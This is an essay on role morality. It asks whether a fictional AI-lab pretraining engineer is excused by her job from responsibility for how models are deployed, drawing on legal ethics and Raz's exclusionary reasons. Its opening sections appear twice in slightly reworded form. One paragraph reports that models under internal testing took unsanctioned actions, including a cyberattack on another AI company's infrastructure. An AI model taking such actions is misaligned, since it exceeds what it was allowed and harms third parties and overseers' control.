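# Role Morality and Whether an Employee's Job Can License Otherwise Wrongful Contributions

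## The claim that building a model is separate from deciding its use

Role morality is the view that a person's social or occupational role changes what they morally may or must do. Lawyers appeal to it when they defend people they believe are guilty, and civil servants do so when they carry out policies they would have voted against. Staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can appeal to a version of it.

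Ruth, an invented engineer, works on pretraining at such a lab. She decides which text goes into the training data and in what proportions, watches the run for weeks, and restarts it when the hardware fails. A friend asks whether she worries about what people will do with the model, or what the model will do by itself. She does, somewhat, but she answers, "My job is to build the model. Others decide deployment." Deployment here covers any use of the trained model, whether the company releases it to the public, sells it to a customer, or uses it internally. Ruth's answer is the builder's claim, which she offers as a reason why she does no wrong, or at least is not answerable.

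An employee needs this defence only if deploying the model would be wrong, or would run a risk that nobody has the right to run. Some people inside the labs think it would. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent.

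Coxon also asked other lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". That thought is similar to Ruth's claim, but it concerns how much difference one person makes, while hers concerns whose job it is to decide. Anybody with the right skills could have the first thought, employed or not. Ruth could also make her claim without any of the motives that the journalist Jasmine Sun described to Qureshi in June 2026, after off-the-record conversations with frontier-lab researchers: optimism about humanity, a belief that the technology is coming regardless, and the wish to stay out of a future "permanent underclass".

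### How a lab divides the work

The division of tasks that Ruth has in mind is real, though titles vary and people move between teams. Pretraining teams train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing and code, which produces a base model with broad abilities that it applies unreliably. Post-training teams then train it on worked examples, ratings of its answers, and tasks with checkable solutions until it follows instructions and can carry out long jobs. Evaluation teams measure what it can do, including abilities the company would rather it lacked, such as breaking into computer networks. Product teams build the applications customers use, policy staff write the rules of use and deal with governments, and the leadership sets the budget, chooses which training runs go ahead, and decides whether to release the model. Ruth does not approve releases and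 may learn the release date when everyone else does.

Building a model and deciding its use are less separate than the list of teams suggests. Nolan also reported that models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. A trained model can evidently do damage before anyone has decided to release it, so "others decide deployment" covers the whole danger only if it covers much more than the launch.

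### Permission, excuse and answerability

Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, uses "role morality" to describe how people apply different standards depending on the role they see themselves playing. One corporate officer explained that what is right in the corporation is what "the guy above you wants from you". People certainly reason this way. Whether they are justified in doing so depends on whether there are role-based permissions, which are moral permissions to do what would otherwise be wrong that a person holds only because of her role.

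The clearest candidates for roles that permit otherwise wrongful conduct come from law. Dale Coventry and Jamie Kunz learned from their client that he had committed a murder for which another man, Alton Logan, was serving a life sentence. They did nothing to help Logan until the client died, 26 years later. A neighbour who knew as much and stayed silent would have done something dreadful. Yet Ethics Unwrapped counts the lawyers' conduct as generally well justified, because they followed proper professional rules and because lawyers help settle disputes and keep order. If that is right, their role gave them a permission (in fact a duty) to stay silent that the neighbour lacks.

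A justification shows that an act was not wrong, while an excuse removes or reduces the blame for a wrong act. Ruth's two sentences could be meant as either, or she might mean a third thing.

She might mean "I did nothing wrong." She would then be offering a justification, and if it succeeds, she has nothing to regret and no reason to stop.

Or she might mean "I did wrong, but I am not to blame". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bradley's Moral Philosophy* sets out the ordinary person's view of blame, from which the Victorian philosopher F. H. Bradley began. The accused must be the same person who acted, the act must have been hers, and she must have had some understanding of its moral quality. Duress and innocent ignorance count in her favour. There is some evidence that engineers have an excuse of this kind. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented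 by AI* (2026) describes interviews with AI and software engineers who could name the risks of their systems, and the safeguards they wanted, but lacked the authority and support to put them in place. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The missing authority helps Ruth's case, but the awareness rules out a plea of ignorance. The interviewees worked across technology, finance, chipmaking and research, so their situation may not be hers. An engineer who cannot add a safeguard can also often leave.

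The remaining possibility is that Ruth means "I owe nobody an explanation". She would then be denying that her friend has any business asking, without taking a position on whether the work is right. Lawyers have a similar doctrine, the principle of nonaccountability, and Ethics Unwrapped paraphrases its blunter uses as "You have no right to criticize me. Shut up." W. Bradley Wendel, a legal ethicist at Cornell whose book *Canceling Lawyers* the site discusses, thinks lawyers owe more than that, partly because few of them represent clients against their will. That reason also applies to Ruth, who chose to seek her job.

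These claims can succeed or fail separately. Wendel believes that lawyers with unpopular clients are often in the right, but that they should still explain themselves, feel qualms about the people they injure, and perhaps even accept those people's blame. An excuse applies to past conduct. It may lead people to judge Ruth less harshly for her last training run, but only a justification would permit her to start the next one on Monday.

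### The claim as an argument

Two sentences at a dinner table are too short to assess. Written out as an argument for a permission, they need something like this:

1. A role can narrow the reasons on which its holder must act.
2. The company has given the question of deployment to other people, who deal with it properly.
3. The company is legitimate enough for its division of tasks to count morally.
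4. Building a model is not itself a wrongful contribution.
5. The builder's own profession allows her to be indifferent to use.

Therefore Ruth does no wrong by building the model, even if the people who decide on deployment later decide badly.

The opening premise is the most philosophical and, in a weak form, the easiest to grant. For example, a judge who has read about the defendant's past in the newspaper sets it aside when the rules exclude it. In *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000), a study of professions whose members act for some people by acting against others, Applbaum asks what could justify leaving good moral reasons out of one's deliberation, and calls this "the problem of restricted reasons." Philosophers disagree about whether roles add new reasons to be weighed, block all outside reasons or exclude only some. Ruth needs a strong form of the premise, in which her role removes the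 prospect that her model will hurt people from her thinking about whether to build it, or at least takes away most of its force there.

If Ruth sets a consideration aside, someone else should take it up. Premise 2 is the mostly factual claim that there are people with the authority to say no who look at the considerations she has set aside and give them roughly the weight they deserve. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team and was writing in a personal capacity, gave some grounds for doubting this in the posts that Nolan quotes. He wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that concern rises with seniority. So the worry has apparently reached the people who decide, but it may not be what settles their decisions.

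The argument needs premise 3 because gangs also divide labour. The driver at a bank robbery has a narrow role and leaves others to decide whether to shoot, but this arrangement doesn't give him permission to take part. His promise to drive doesn't either, because a promise to wrong another person has no moral force, as Applbaum argues using the examples of contract killers and contract liars. An employment contract is therefore not enough to support the argument. The company also needs legitimacy, meaning the standing to bind or permit people by its rules even when those rules are imperfect. It is an open question where a private firm would get enough legitimacy to permit its staff to endanger outsiders.

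On a strong reading of premise 4, a builder never contributes wrongfully to what others do with her product. That would make the rest of the argument unnecessary, since Ruth would need no permission from her job, and a hobbyist training the same model in a garage would be as innocent as she is. An argument from role morality needs a weaker reading, on which building the model may be dangerous, and may be wrong for a person acting alone, but nothing in the act itself prevents a good division of tasks from permitting it. Ruth's knowledge might prevent it, however. If she knows that the leadership will release the model whatever the tests find, she can hardly say that she has left the question of release open for them.

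As for premise 5, employees often hold two roles at once. Ethics Unwrapped describes a physician who examined an injured plaintiff for an insurance company, found a life-threatening brain aneurysm, and did not tell him. The physician had done his job as the insurer's expert witness but failed in an obvious duty as a doctor, and the insurer had no power to release him from that duty. If engineers or scientists have duties of their own about the use of what they make, a lab cannot cancel those duties by assigning decisions about use to someone else.

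Safety staff have a variant of the claim: "My job is to make the model less dangerous; others decide what to build and when to ship it." Unlike Ruth, a safety researcher cannot claim indifference to how the model is used, because its use is her subject. She relies instead on the belief that her contribution is good, and on other people listening to her. How far they listen depends partly on the organisation. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that his team's bottleneck had moved from working out the ideal approach to getting obviously useful work adopted inside a complicated company. A single project can also be both safety work and capabilities work (work meant to make models able to do more), which makes the variant harder to defend.

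### Necessary offices, stations and professions

Ruth's defence has a long history, but its older forms support her less than one might expect. In a 1588 piece in *Essays of Michel de Montaigne*, Montaigne wrote that every government has "necessary offices" that are vicious as well as abject, and that hold society together much as poisons can preserve health. He says the public good requires men to betray, lie and massacre, but that those who do so sacrifice their honour and conscience. He would leave the task to people who are "more obedient and more supple". If ordered to lie and betray for some notable service, he would rather go to the galleys. He approves of the kings of Egypt, who made their judges swear never to act against conscience, even at the king's own command. Necessity, on this account, shows that it is useful for somebody to do the deed, but does not make the deed any less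 vicious.

Elsewhere Montaigne sounds much more like Ruth. In *On Conserving One's Will*, he looks back on his years in municipal office and remarks that "The Mayor of Bordeaux and Montaigne have ever been two". An honest man, he goes on, is "not accountable for the vice or absurdity of his employment", and need not refuse it on that ground, since it is the custom of the country and there is money in it. I think the most natural way to reconcile the two essays is to separate the vices found in a calling from vicious acts that a superior orders. A financier may enter a trade full of knaves, provided he does not pretend they are honest or become a knave himself. Ruth's case then depends on whether her own work is wrong or only the trade around it.

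## The claim that building a model is separate from deciding its use

Role morality is the view that a social or occupational role changes what its holder morally may or must do. Lawyers appeal to it when they defend people they believe guilty, and civil servants when they carry out policies they would have voted against. Staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could appeal to a version of it too.

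Ruth, an invented engineer, works on pretraining at such a lab. She decides which text goes into the training data and in what proportions, monitors the run for weeks, and restarts it when the hardware fails. A friend asks whether she worries about what people will do with the model, or what the model will do by itself. She does, somewhat, but she answers, "My job is to build the model. Others decide deployment." Deployment here means any use of the trained model, whether the company releases it to the public, sells it to a customer, or uses it internally. Ruth's answer is the builder's claim, which she offers as a reason why she does no wrong, or at least why she is not answerable.

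The claim matters as a defence only if deployment would be wrong, or would run a risk that nobody has the right to run. Some people inside the labs think it would. After three years of research into training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent.

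Coxon also asked other lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". That thought is close to Ruth's, but it is about how much difference one person makes, and anyone with the right skills could have it, employed or not. Ruth's claim is about whose job it is to decide. She could make it without any of the motives that the journalist Jasmine Sun described to Qureshi in June 2026, after off-the-record conversations with frontier-lab researchers: optimism about humanity, a belief that the technology is coming regardless, and the wish to stay out of a future "permanent underclass".

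### How a lab divides the work

The division of tasks that Ruth has in mind does exist. Pretraining teams train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing and code, which produces a base model that has broad abilities but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training teams train it further on worked examples, ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable solutions, until it follows instructions and can carry out long jobs. Evaluation teams measure what it can do, including things the company would rather it couldn't, such as breaking into computer networks. Product teams build the applications customers use, policy staff write the rules of use and deal with governments, and the leadership sets the budget, chooses which training runs go ahead and decides whether to release the model. Titles vary, and people move between teams. Still, Ruth doesn't approve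 releases and may learn the release date only when everyone else does.

The boundary between building a model and deciding its use is less clear than the list of teams suggests. Nolan also reported that models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. A trained model can evidently do damage before anyone decides to release it, so the claim that "others decide deployment" accounts for all the danger only if "deployment" means much more than the launch.

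### Permission, excuse and answerability

Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, treats role morality as a fact about behaviour, namely that people apply different standards depending on the role they see themselves playing. One corporate officer explained that what is right in the corporation is what "the guy above you wants from you". Whether people are justified in reasoning this way depends on whether there are role-based permissions, which are moral permissions to do what would otherwise be wrong that a person holds only because of her role.

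The clearest candidates for a job that licenses otherwise wrongful conduct come from law. Dale Coventry and Jamie Kunz learned from their client that he had committed a murder for which another man, Alton Logan, was serving a life sentence. They did nothing to help Logan until the client died 26 years later. A neighbour who knew this and stayed silent would have done something dreadful. Yet Ethics Unwrapped describes the lawyers' conduct as generally well justified, because they followed proper professional rules and because lawyers help settle disputes and keep order. If that is right, their role gave them a permission, and in fact a duty, to stay silent that the neighbour lacked.

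A justification shows that an act was not wrong, whereas an excuse removes or reduces the blame for an act that was wrong. Ruth's two sentences could be either, or she might mean a third thing.

She might mean "I did nothing wrong". This is a claim to a justification, and if it succeeds she has no reason to stop.

Ruth might instead mean that she did wrong but is not to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bradley’s Moral Philosophy* sets out the ordinary view of blame from which the Victorian philosopher F. H. Bradley began. On this view, the accused must be the same person who acted, the act must have been hers, and she must have had some understanding of its moral quality. Duress and innocent ignorance count in her favour. There is some evidence that some engineers have an excuse of this kind. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by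 AI* (2026) reports that the AI and software engineers interviewed could name their systems' risks and the safeguards they wanted, but often lacked the authority and support to put those safeguards in place. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". If Ruth is in the same position, her lack of authority counts in her favour, but she cannot plead ignorance. Her situation may differ, though, because the interviewees worked across technology, finance, chipmaking and research, and an engineer who cannot add a safeguard can often still leave the job.

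The remaining possibility is that Ruth means "I owe nobody an explanation". She would then be denying that her friend has any business asking, without taking a position on whether the work is right. Lawyers have a similar doctrine, the principle of nonaccountability, and Ethics Unwrapped paraphrases its blunter uses as "You have no right to criticize me. Shut up." W. Bradley Wendel, a legal ethicist at Cornell whose book *Canceling Lawyers* the site discusses, thinks lawyers owe more than that. Few lawyers represent clients against their will, and Ruth also chose to apply for her job.

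These claims can succeed or fail separately. Wendel strongly supports lawyers who take unpopular clients, but he still wants them to explain themselves, to feel qualms about the people they injure, and perhaps even to accept blame from those people. An excuse applies only to what someone has already done. It may soften what people think of Ruth's last training run, but only a justification would make it permissible for her to start the next one on Monday.

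### The claim as an argument

Two sentences to a friend are too short to assess. Written out as an argument for a permission, they need something like this:

1. A role can narrow the reasons on which its holder must act.
2. The company has given the question of deployment to other people, who deal with it properly.
3. The company is legitimate enough for its division of tasks to count morally.
4. Building a model is not itself a wrongful contribution.
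5. The builder's own profession allows her to be indifferent to use.

Therefore Ruth does no wrong by building the model, even if the people who decide on deployment get a particular decision wrong.

The first premise is the most philosophical and, in a weak form, the easiest to grant. For example, a judge who has read about the defendant's past in the newspaper sets it aside when the rules exclude it. In *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000), a study of professions whose members act for some people by acting against others, Applbaum discusses "the problem of restricted reasons", which is the question of what could justify leaving good moral reasons out of one's deliberation. Philosophers disagree about whether roles add reasons to be weighed, block all outside reasons, or exclude only some. Ruth needs a stronger version of the premise, in which her role excludes the prospect that her model will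 hurt people from her decision about whether to build it, or at least removes most of that prospect's force.

If Ruth sets a consideration aside, someone else should take it up. Premise 2 is the mostly factual claim that people with the authority to say no look at the considerations she has set aside and give them roughly the weight they deserve. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, gave some grounds for doubting this in the posts that Nolan quotes. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that concern rises with seniority. So the people who make the decisions apparently share this concern, though it may not determine what they decide.

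The argument needs premise 3 because gangs divide labour too. The driver in a bank robbery has a narrow role and leaves others to decide whether to shoot, but that doesn't make it permissible for him to take part. His promise to drive doesn't make it permissible either. Applbaum uses the examples of contract killers and contract liars to argue that a promise to wrong another person has no moral force. An employment contract alone therefore cannot justify an employee's otherwise wrongful contribution. The company also needs legitimacy, meaning the standing to bind or permit people by its rules even when those rules are imperfect. It is not obvious how a private firm would get enough legitimacy to permit its staff to endanger outsiders.

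If premise 4 means that a builder never contributes wrongfully to what others do with her product, most of the argument is unnecessary. Ruth would need no special permission from her job, because a hobbyist who trained the same model would be as innocent as she is. An argument from role morality needs only a weaker premise, that building the model may be dangerous, and may be wrong for a person acting alone, but nothing in the act itself prevents a good division of tasks from permitting it. Ruth's own knowledge might still prevent it. If she knows that the leadership will release the model whatever the tests find, she can hardly say that she has left the question of its use open for them.

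As for premise 5, employees often hold two roles at once. Ethics Unwrapped describes a physician who examined an injured plaintiff for an insurance company, found a life-threatening brain aneurysm, and kept it from the plaintiff. He had done his job as the insurer's expert witness but failed in an obvious duty as a doctor, and the insurer had no power to release him from that duty. If engineers or scientists have duties of their own about the use of what they make, a lab cannot cancel those duties by the way it divides up the work.

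Safety staff have a variant of the claim: "My job is to make the model less dangerous; others decide what to build and when to ship it." A safety researcher cannot say she is indifferent to how the model is used, because that is what she studies. She relies instead on the belief that her contribution is good and on other people acting on it, which takes effort to bring about. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that his team's bottleneck had moved from working out the ideal approach to getting obviously useful work adopted inside a complicated organisation.

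### Necessary offices, stations and professions

Ruth's defence is old, but its earlier forms support her less than one might expect. In a 1588 essay in *Essays of Michel de Montaigne*, Montaigne wrote that every government has "necessary offices" that are vicious and abject, and that serve society much as poisons can serve health. In his view, the public good requires men to betray, lie and massacre, but he does not conclude that those who do so remain innocent. He says they sacrifice their honour and conscience, and he proposes to leave such work to people who are "more obedient and more supple". If ordered to lie and betray for some notable service, he would ask to be sent to the galleys instead. He admires the kings of Egypt, who made their judges swear never to act against conscience, even at the king's own command.

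Elsewhere, in *On Conserving One's Will*, Montaigne sounds much more like Ruth. He says of his time in municipal office that "The Mayor of Bordeaux and Montaigne have ever been two". He argues that an honest man is "not accountable for the vice or absurdity of his employment" and need not refuse it for that reason, since it is the custom of the country and there is money in it. Perhaps we can reconcile the essays by separating the vices common in a calling from vicious acts that a superior orders. A financier may enter a trade full of knaves, provided he does not blind himself to the knavery, but he may not become a knave himself. Ruth's case then depends on whether the wrong is part of the work she does or only common in the trade around her.

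Bradley supplied the best-known slogan, "my station and its duties", in *Ethical Studies* (1876). On the view he presents under that name, people are shaped by their family, profession and state, and their duties come from the place they occupy there. Someone who does her work in the world is good despite her faults. This view would strongly support Ruth. Bradley, however, went on to object that the community may itself be rotten, that people who know other societies will judge their own by comparison, and that a person is more than their station. Scholars have therefore stopped reducing his ethics to the slogan, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They still dispute how much of it he kept. On one recent reading, by Babushkina, a social demand becomes a moral obligation only when it is justified from an ideal point of view, so Ruth would still have to show that the demands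 of her job are justified.

The modern debate starts with Richard Wasserstrom's 1975 essay on lawyers as professionals, which asked whether the lawyer's role makes its holder "at best systematically amoral" toward everyone except the client. More than twenty years later Cohen, a law professor at Virginia, complained that legal ethics had been preoccupied ever since with the wrong questions, this one and a companion question about how lawyers treat their clients. Wasserstrom's question is close to the right one for the builder's claim, though. He described the lawyer as an "amoral technician" whose skills are at the client's disposal for any legal end. His other examples of what he called role-differentiated behaviour included the scientist, who extends human knowledge, of atomic theory for instance, without considering what people will do with it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 25 Wasserstrom,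 “Lawyers as Professionals”*, teaching notes on the essay, asks students whether that is a fair picture of science. The notes also point out that parents, doctors and lawyers owe special duties to particular people, and that scientists perhaps do not. Ruth has no client or patient whose interests could explain why she may neglect everyone else's.

Wasserstrom accepted the amoral role in one area, criminal defence. Punishment takes away a person's liberty, the state has vast resources for prosecuting, punishing even the guilty is open to doubt, and the proceeding is adversarial, so someone else argues the other side. He doubted that this justification extended much further, even to the rest of legal practice, and he thought that arguments of this type require great confidence in the institution. Few of these reasons apply to a pretraining team. Ruth is not defending an accused person, and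 she has no opposing counsel; the evaluation team comes closest, but it has the same employer. Wasserstrom put the burden of proof on whoever defends role-differentiated behaviour, and MIT OpenCourseWare adds that the arguments must presumably come from outside the role. Ruth therefore cannot justify leaving deployment to others just by saying that this is what pretraining engineers do.

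## Three accounts of how a job changes what a person may do

Ruth's argument assumes that a role can narrow the reasons on which its holder must act. Russell (2025), in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, sorts the ways philosophers have understood roles into three models. On the balancing model, a role gives its holder extra reasons, which she must weigh against every reason she would have had anyway. On the shielding model, a legitimate role has its own moral code, and reasons from outside it have no bearing on what its holder should do. If business roles work this way, criticizing a sales manager as unfair or uncharitable may be misplaced, since those standards don't apply to her at work. Russell defends the filtering model, on which a role screens out some outside reasons and leaves the others in force.

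### A regulator, two defence lawyers and a lobbyist

Russell compares the models on two real cases and a satirical one. On 18 November 2007 the nuclear reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, closed for routine maintenance, and inspectors from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission learned that its cooling pumps lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators. The commission decided to keep the reactor closed until the generators were in place. But Chalk River was one of a handful of reactors worldwide that produced medical isotopes, which hospitals use in tens of millions of scans and cancer treatments a year. Within weeks, hospitals were running short.

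The prime minister and the natural resources minister, Gary Lunn, pressed the commission's president, Linda Keen, to approve an immediate restart, but she refused. Keen put the risk of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times what international standards tolerate, and said her commission had no authority to take isotopes into account. The House of Commons then voted unanimously for emergency legislation to restart the reactor as soon as 16 December. Keen thought this entirely proper, because weighing nuclear safety against medical need was a job for elected representatives. She objected to the informal pressure to change her ruling. She lost her post soon afterwards. Russell assumes, for the sake of argument, that Parliament weighed the reasons correctly and that restarting the reactor was the better course, but still thinks Keen was right to refuse.

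The Buried Bodies case began in 1973, when Robert Garrow attacked a group of friends camping in upstate New York and murdered one of them. He told his lawyers, Frank Armani and Francis Belge, in confidence that he had also killed two other teenagers. They went into the woods, found the bodies and told nobody, even when the victims' parents, some of whom knew Armani, appealed to him directly. They did hint to the prosecution that they could help with two unsolved murders in exchange for a lighter sentence for Garrow, but the prosecution refused. The secret came out only at the trial, when Garrow admitted all his murders in support of an insanity plea. The lawyers received hate mail and death threats. Belge was also charged with failing to report a body, and a victim's parents filed an ethics complaint against him. Neither the charge nor the complaint succeeded, and both the judge and the professional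 committee praised him.

Nick Naylor, the main character of the film *Thank You for Smoking* (2005), is the tobacco industry's chief lobbyist. He charms hostile talk-show audiences, talks a state congress out of putting poison labels on cigarette boxes, and avoids outright lies. He tells his son that the job requires "moral flexibility" and compares himself to a lawyer who defends a child murderer, arguing that if everyone deserves a fair defence, so do multinational corporations. Russell treats Naylor's role as legitimate because Naylor promotes a legal business through democratic procedures, but allows that the interests Naylor serves may be worth very little.

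### Balancing

The balancing model uses only first-order reasons, considerations that count directly for or against an act. Each has some weight. A doctor's noon appointment with a patient is a reason to be at the clinic, and a road accident outside her house is a reason to stay and help. On this model a role only adds first-order reasons, so its holder should do whatever all her reasons together favour. Russell attributes views of this type to Alan Goldman, Judith Andre and Applbaum. Goldman, for example, denies that people in roles may ignore or discount considerations that would otherwise be decisive.

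David Luban, a legal philosopher, developed the model most explicitly in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988). *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?* (Wasserman 1990), a review of the book, sets out the steps. Someone whose role leads her to do what ordinary morality condemns must show that the institution is morally good, that its structure calls for the role, that the role calls for a certain obligation, and that the obligation requires the act. Luban's example is a logistics officer for a famine charity who needs trucks from a local boss to get food to a starving village. She overhears the boss sending a man to commit a murder, and the boss tells her that she will get no trucks if the victim escapes. Luban thinks her reasons for silence outweigh what she owes the victim, because the food will save many lives. An anthropologist in the same village, with research at stake instead of food, would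 have to speak up.

A weakly justified institution can therefore license very little. According to Ellmann (1990), in *Lawyering for Justice in a Flawed Democracy*, Luban thinks that much of the American adversary system has only the modest justification that a better system would be hard to devise and introduce. He thinks this justifies keeping the system but doesn't permit its lawyers to violate ordinary morality, except in cases such as criminal defence, where a weak party faces a powerful one.

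For Luban, a role obligation gives way in a particular case if the good that breaking it would do outweighs the damage to the institution's mission. He thought Armani and Belge's silence passed this test. Defendants need protection against an overreaching state, an adequate defence depends on confidentiality, and confidentiality required the lawyers to keep silent.

Wasserman objects that "required" changes its meaning during Luban's argument. The logistics officer's silence is necessary to get the trucks, and so to save lives, whereas the rule merely prescribes the lawyers' silence. They could have tipped off the police without their client suspecting anything, and criminal defence would have gone on much as before. It depends on the general practice of confidentiality, which one breach hardly affects. Wasserman concludes that Luban's reasoning suits a legislator designing the lawyer's role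 better than a lawyer deciding what to do in it. If Armani and Belge were right, he suggests, ordinary morality may explain why. Perhaps they had encouraged Garrow to confide in them by promising secrecy, and people should keep their promises. He quotes a similar point from Andre, who observes that we can ask what parents owe their children without asking whether the family is a good institution, because these particular children depend on them.

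Luban changed his position in the same issue of the *Maryland Law Review*. His *Freedom and Constraint in Legal Ethics* (1990) treats role obligations as "defeasible presumptions", which, as Russell explains, only particularly strong outside reasons can defeat. A slight advantage would then no longer justify breaking a confidence, though the parents' anguish might. Russell doubts that the revision fits the spirit of the balancing model, citing criticism by Tim Dare, a philosopher who defends the lawyer's traditional role. The difficulty seems to be that if an obligation counts for more than the good it does in a particular case, something besides the balance of reasons in that case must explain the extra weight. Dare also argues that balancing leaves roles with no function, since lawyers end up deliberating simply as persons.

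Chalk River raises the same problem. If the need for isotopes outweighed the risk, then on the balancing model Keen should have approved the restart, and she was wrong to think the question was someone else's to decide. A balancing theorist has a better reply here than Russell allows. A regulator who visibly gives in to ministers may weaken every later safety ruling, and that damage counts too. Wasserman himself contrasts one lawyer's lapse with a court's decision to admit illegally obtained evidence, which may really undermine the policy behind the rule, and Keen's ruling was likewise official and public. But this reply doesn't fit Keen's own account. She said that weighing the isotopes was not her job, rather than that she had weighed them against the value of an independent regulator.

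Naylor is an easier case for the model. His reasons for promoting cigarettes are weak, so he ought to resign, or perhaps do the job badly on purpose. Russell thinks this conclusion is too hasty, because a role's legitimacy should count for something even when its ends are poor.

### Shielding

On the shielding model, reasons from outside a role bear on whether the role is legitimate. If it is, its existing rules alone determine what its holder should do, even when those rules are unwise. A role either meets the threshold for legitimacy or does not, and an illegitimate role does not shield its holder.

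Dare calls his version "the indirect approach" because ordinary morality justifies the role, and the role's rules then govern conduct. *Virtue Ethics and Legal Ethics* (Dare 1998) gives a political argument for following those rules. Citizens disagree deeply and reasonably about what is good, so they need procedures that even the losing side can accept as fair. These procedures exist because private judgements conflict, and someone who overrides one because she disagrees with it has forgotten this. Dare adds that clients need to know which moral code their lawyer will follow, and that they can know this only if the code is public and uniform.

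Michael Quinlan, a British civil servant, defended role morality with an example. Suppose somebody asks whether the prime minister is doing a good job. A cabinet minister must say yes, an opposition front-bencher must say no, and a civil servant must decline to answer. Only a media commentator can say what he thinks, but Quinlan considered it silly to infer that the commentator's profession is more moral than the others.

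By this standard Keen, Armani, Belge and Naylor all acted permissibly, and Russell objects that the verdict is too uniform. Keen seems plainly admirable, the lawyers' silence is hard to accept, and Naylor's conduct is worse. Quinlan could reply that some temperaments don't suit some jobs, but a person who condemns tobacco lobbying isn't just saying that she would be bad at it.

Dare has a partial reply, since he gives lawyers less latitude than the image of a shield suggests. His *The Counsel of Rogues?* (2009) argues that people often mischaracterise the moral implications of the standard view of the lawyer's role. As Russell explains, Dare asks lawyers for "mere-zeal" in pursuing a client's legal rights and rejects "hyper-zeal" in pursuing whatever interests the client happens to have. Naylor is clearly hyper-zealous, but it is less clear that this counts against Naylor, because he is not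 a lawyer.

Even defenders of strong roles tend to make exceptions. Quinlan held that people at work must still be honest and avoid hurting others gratuitously. Milton Friedman, who argued that a corporate manager's responsibility is to increase profits, added that she must do so within "ethical custom". If a role's actual rules settle what its holder may do, it is unclear where these limits come from. A shielding theorist could answer that a role demanding gratuitous cruelty would not be legitimate. But if legitimacy is judged for the role as a whole, one cruel rule would remove its holder's protection for everything else she does at work. If each rule is judged separately, reasons from outside the role are being applied selectively, which is close to what Russell proposes.

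### Exclusionary reasons and filtering

The main idea of the filtering model comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In Raz's example, a commanding officer orders a soldier, Jeremy, to take and use a tradesman's van. A friend gives Jeremy strong reasons to disobey. Jeremy admits that the friend may have a case, but replies that orders are orders and that a subordinate doesn't decide what is best.

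Jeremy is appealing to a second-order reason rather than claiming that the order outweighs his friend's reasons. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, for other reasons. Specifically, the order gives him an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain first-order reasons, however weighty they are. In *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, Heuer (2023) explains that Raz understood some obligations as "protected reasons", which combine a first-order reason to do something with an exclusionary reason that protects it. Such an obligation need not be especially strong, and other reasons may still defeat it. In Heuer's example, a promise to have lunch with a friend may give way when an elderly relative urgently needs help.

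Exclusion also has a limited scope. If the officer ordered Jeremy to torture the van's owner, Jeremy should refuse, because his duty to obey does not exclude his reason not to torture. Russell concedes that the other models can support the same verdict. A balancing theorist can say that no order could outweigh the reasons against torture, and a shielding theorist can say that the Geneva Conventions are among the rules of a soldier's role. The order about the van is a better test of balancing. If the friend's reasons outweigh all the reasons to obey, a balancing theorist must tell Jeremy to disobey, but Raz argues that a subordinate may still be bound to obey.

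Russell extends this analysis to roles with more complicated duties than obedience. The more justified a role is, the more its first-order reasons weigh. The role's legitimacy determines whether it can exclude other reasons from consideration. If it excludes none, the model is the same as balancing all the reasons.

Keen illustrates the filtering model best. The isotope shortage was a strong reason to restart the reactor, but her office required her to disregard it. Had she given in, she would have done what the balance of first-order reasons supported, but she would have exceeded her authority. Russell calls her steadiness professional integrity.

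Armani and Belge had difficulty knowing how much their role excluded. The code of the time told lawyers to preserve their clients' secrets, but it was so confusing that its reformers likened interpreting it to "a three-dimensional chess game". The lawyers could reasonably have wondered whether the deaths of two teenagers were an exception. The current American Bar Association rules allow lawyers to disclose a secret to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, but that exception would not have applied because the victims were already dead. Russell is inclined to think, with some disquiet, that the lawyers were obliged to stay silent. On this account, the parents' grief was still a strong reason to disclose, but the lawyers' role kept them from acting on it, which explains why Armani felt so torn.

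Naylor's filter is different because nobody requires him to ignore lung cancer. His employers want him to promote their interests and leave him to choose how. Raz calls this latitude a second-order permission, which allows its holder to set certain reasons aside but does not require it. Russell grants that Naylor stays within his rights. But a person who says obnoxious things can't answer criticism of them by pointing to his right to free speech. Likewise, critics can hold against Naylor every reason he could have acted on but chose not to.

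Luban worried that, on Raz's analysis of exclusionary reasons, people in roles "need not think about moral issues at all". Wasserman reports Luban's view that only a "moral prig" or a moral monster could stick to an unqualified rule of exclusion. Russell replies that it takes moral judgement to keep track of what a role excludes, particularly when people dispute its limits. Moreover, an exclusionary reason is a reason not to *act* on certain considerations, so Armani was still free to think about the parents, as he evidently did.

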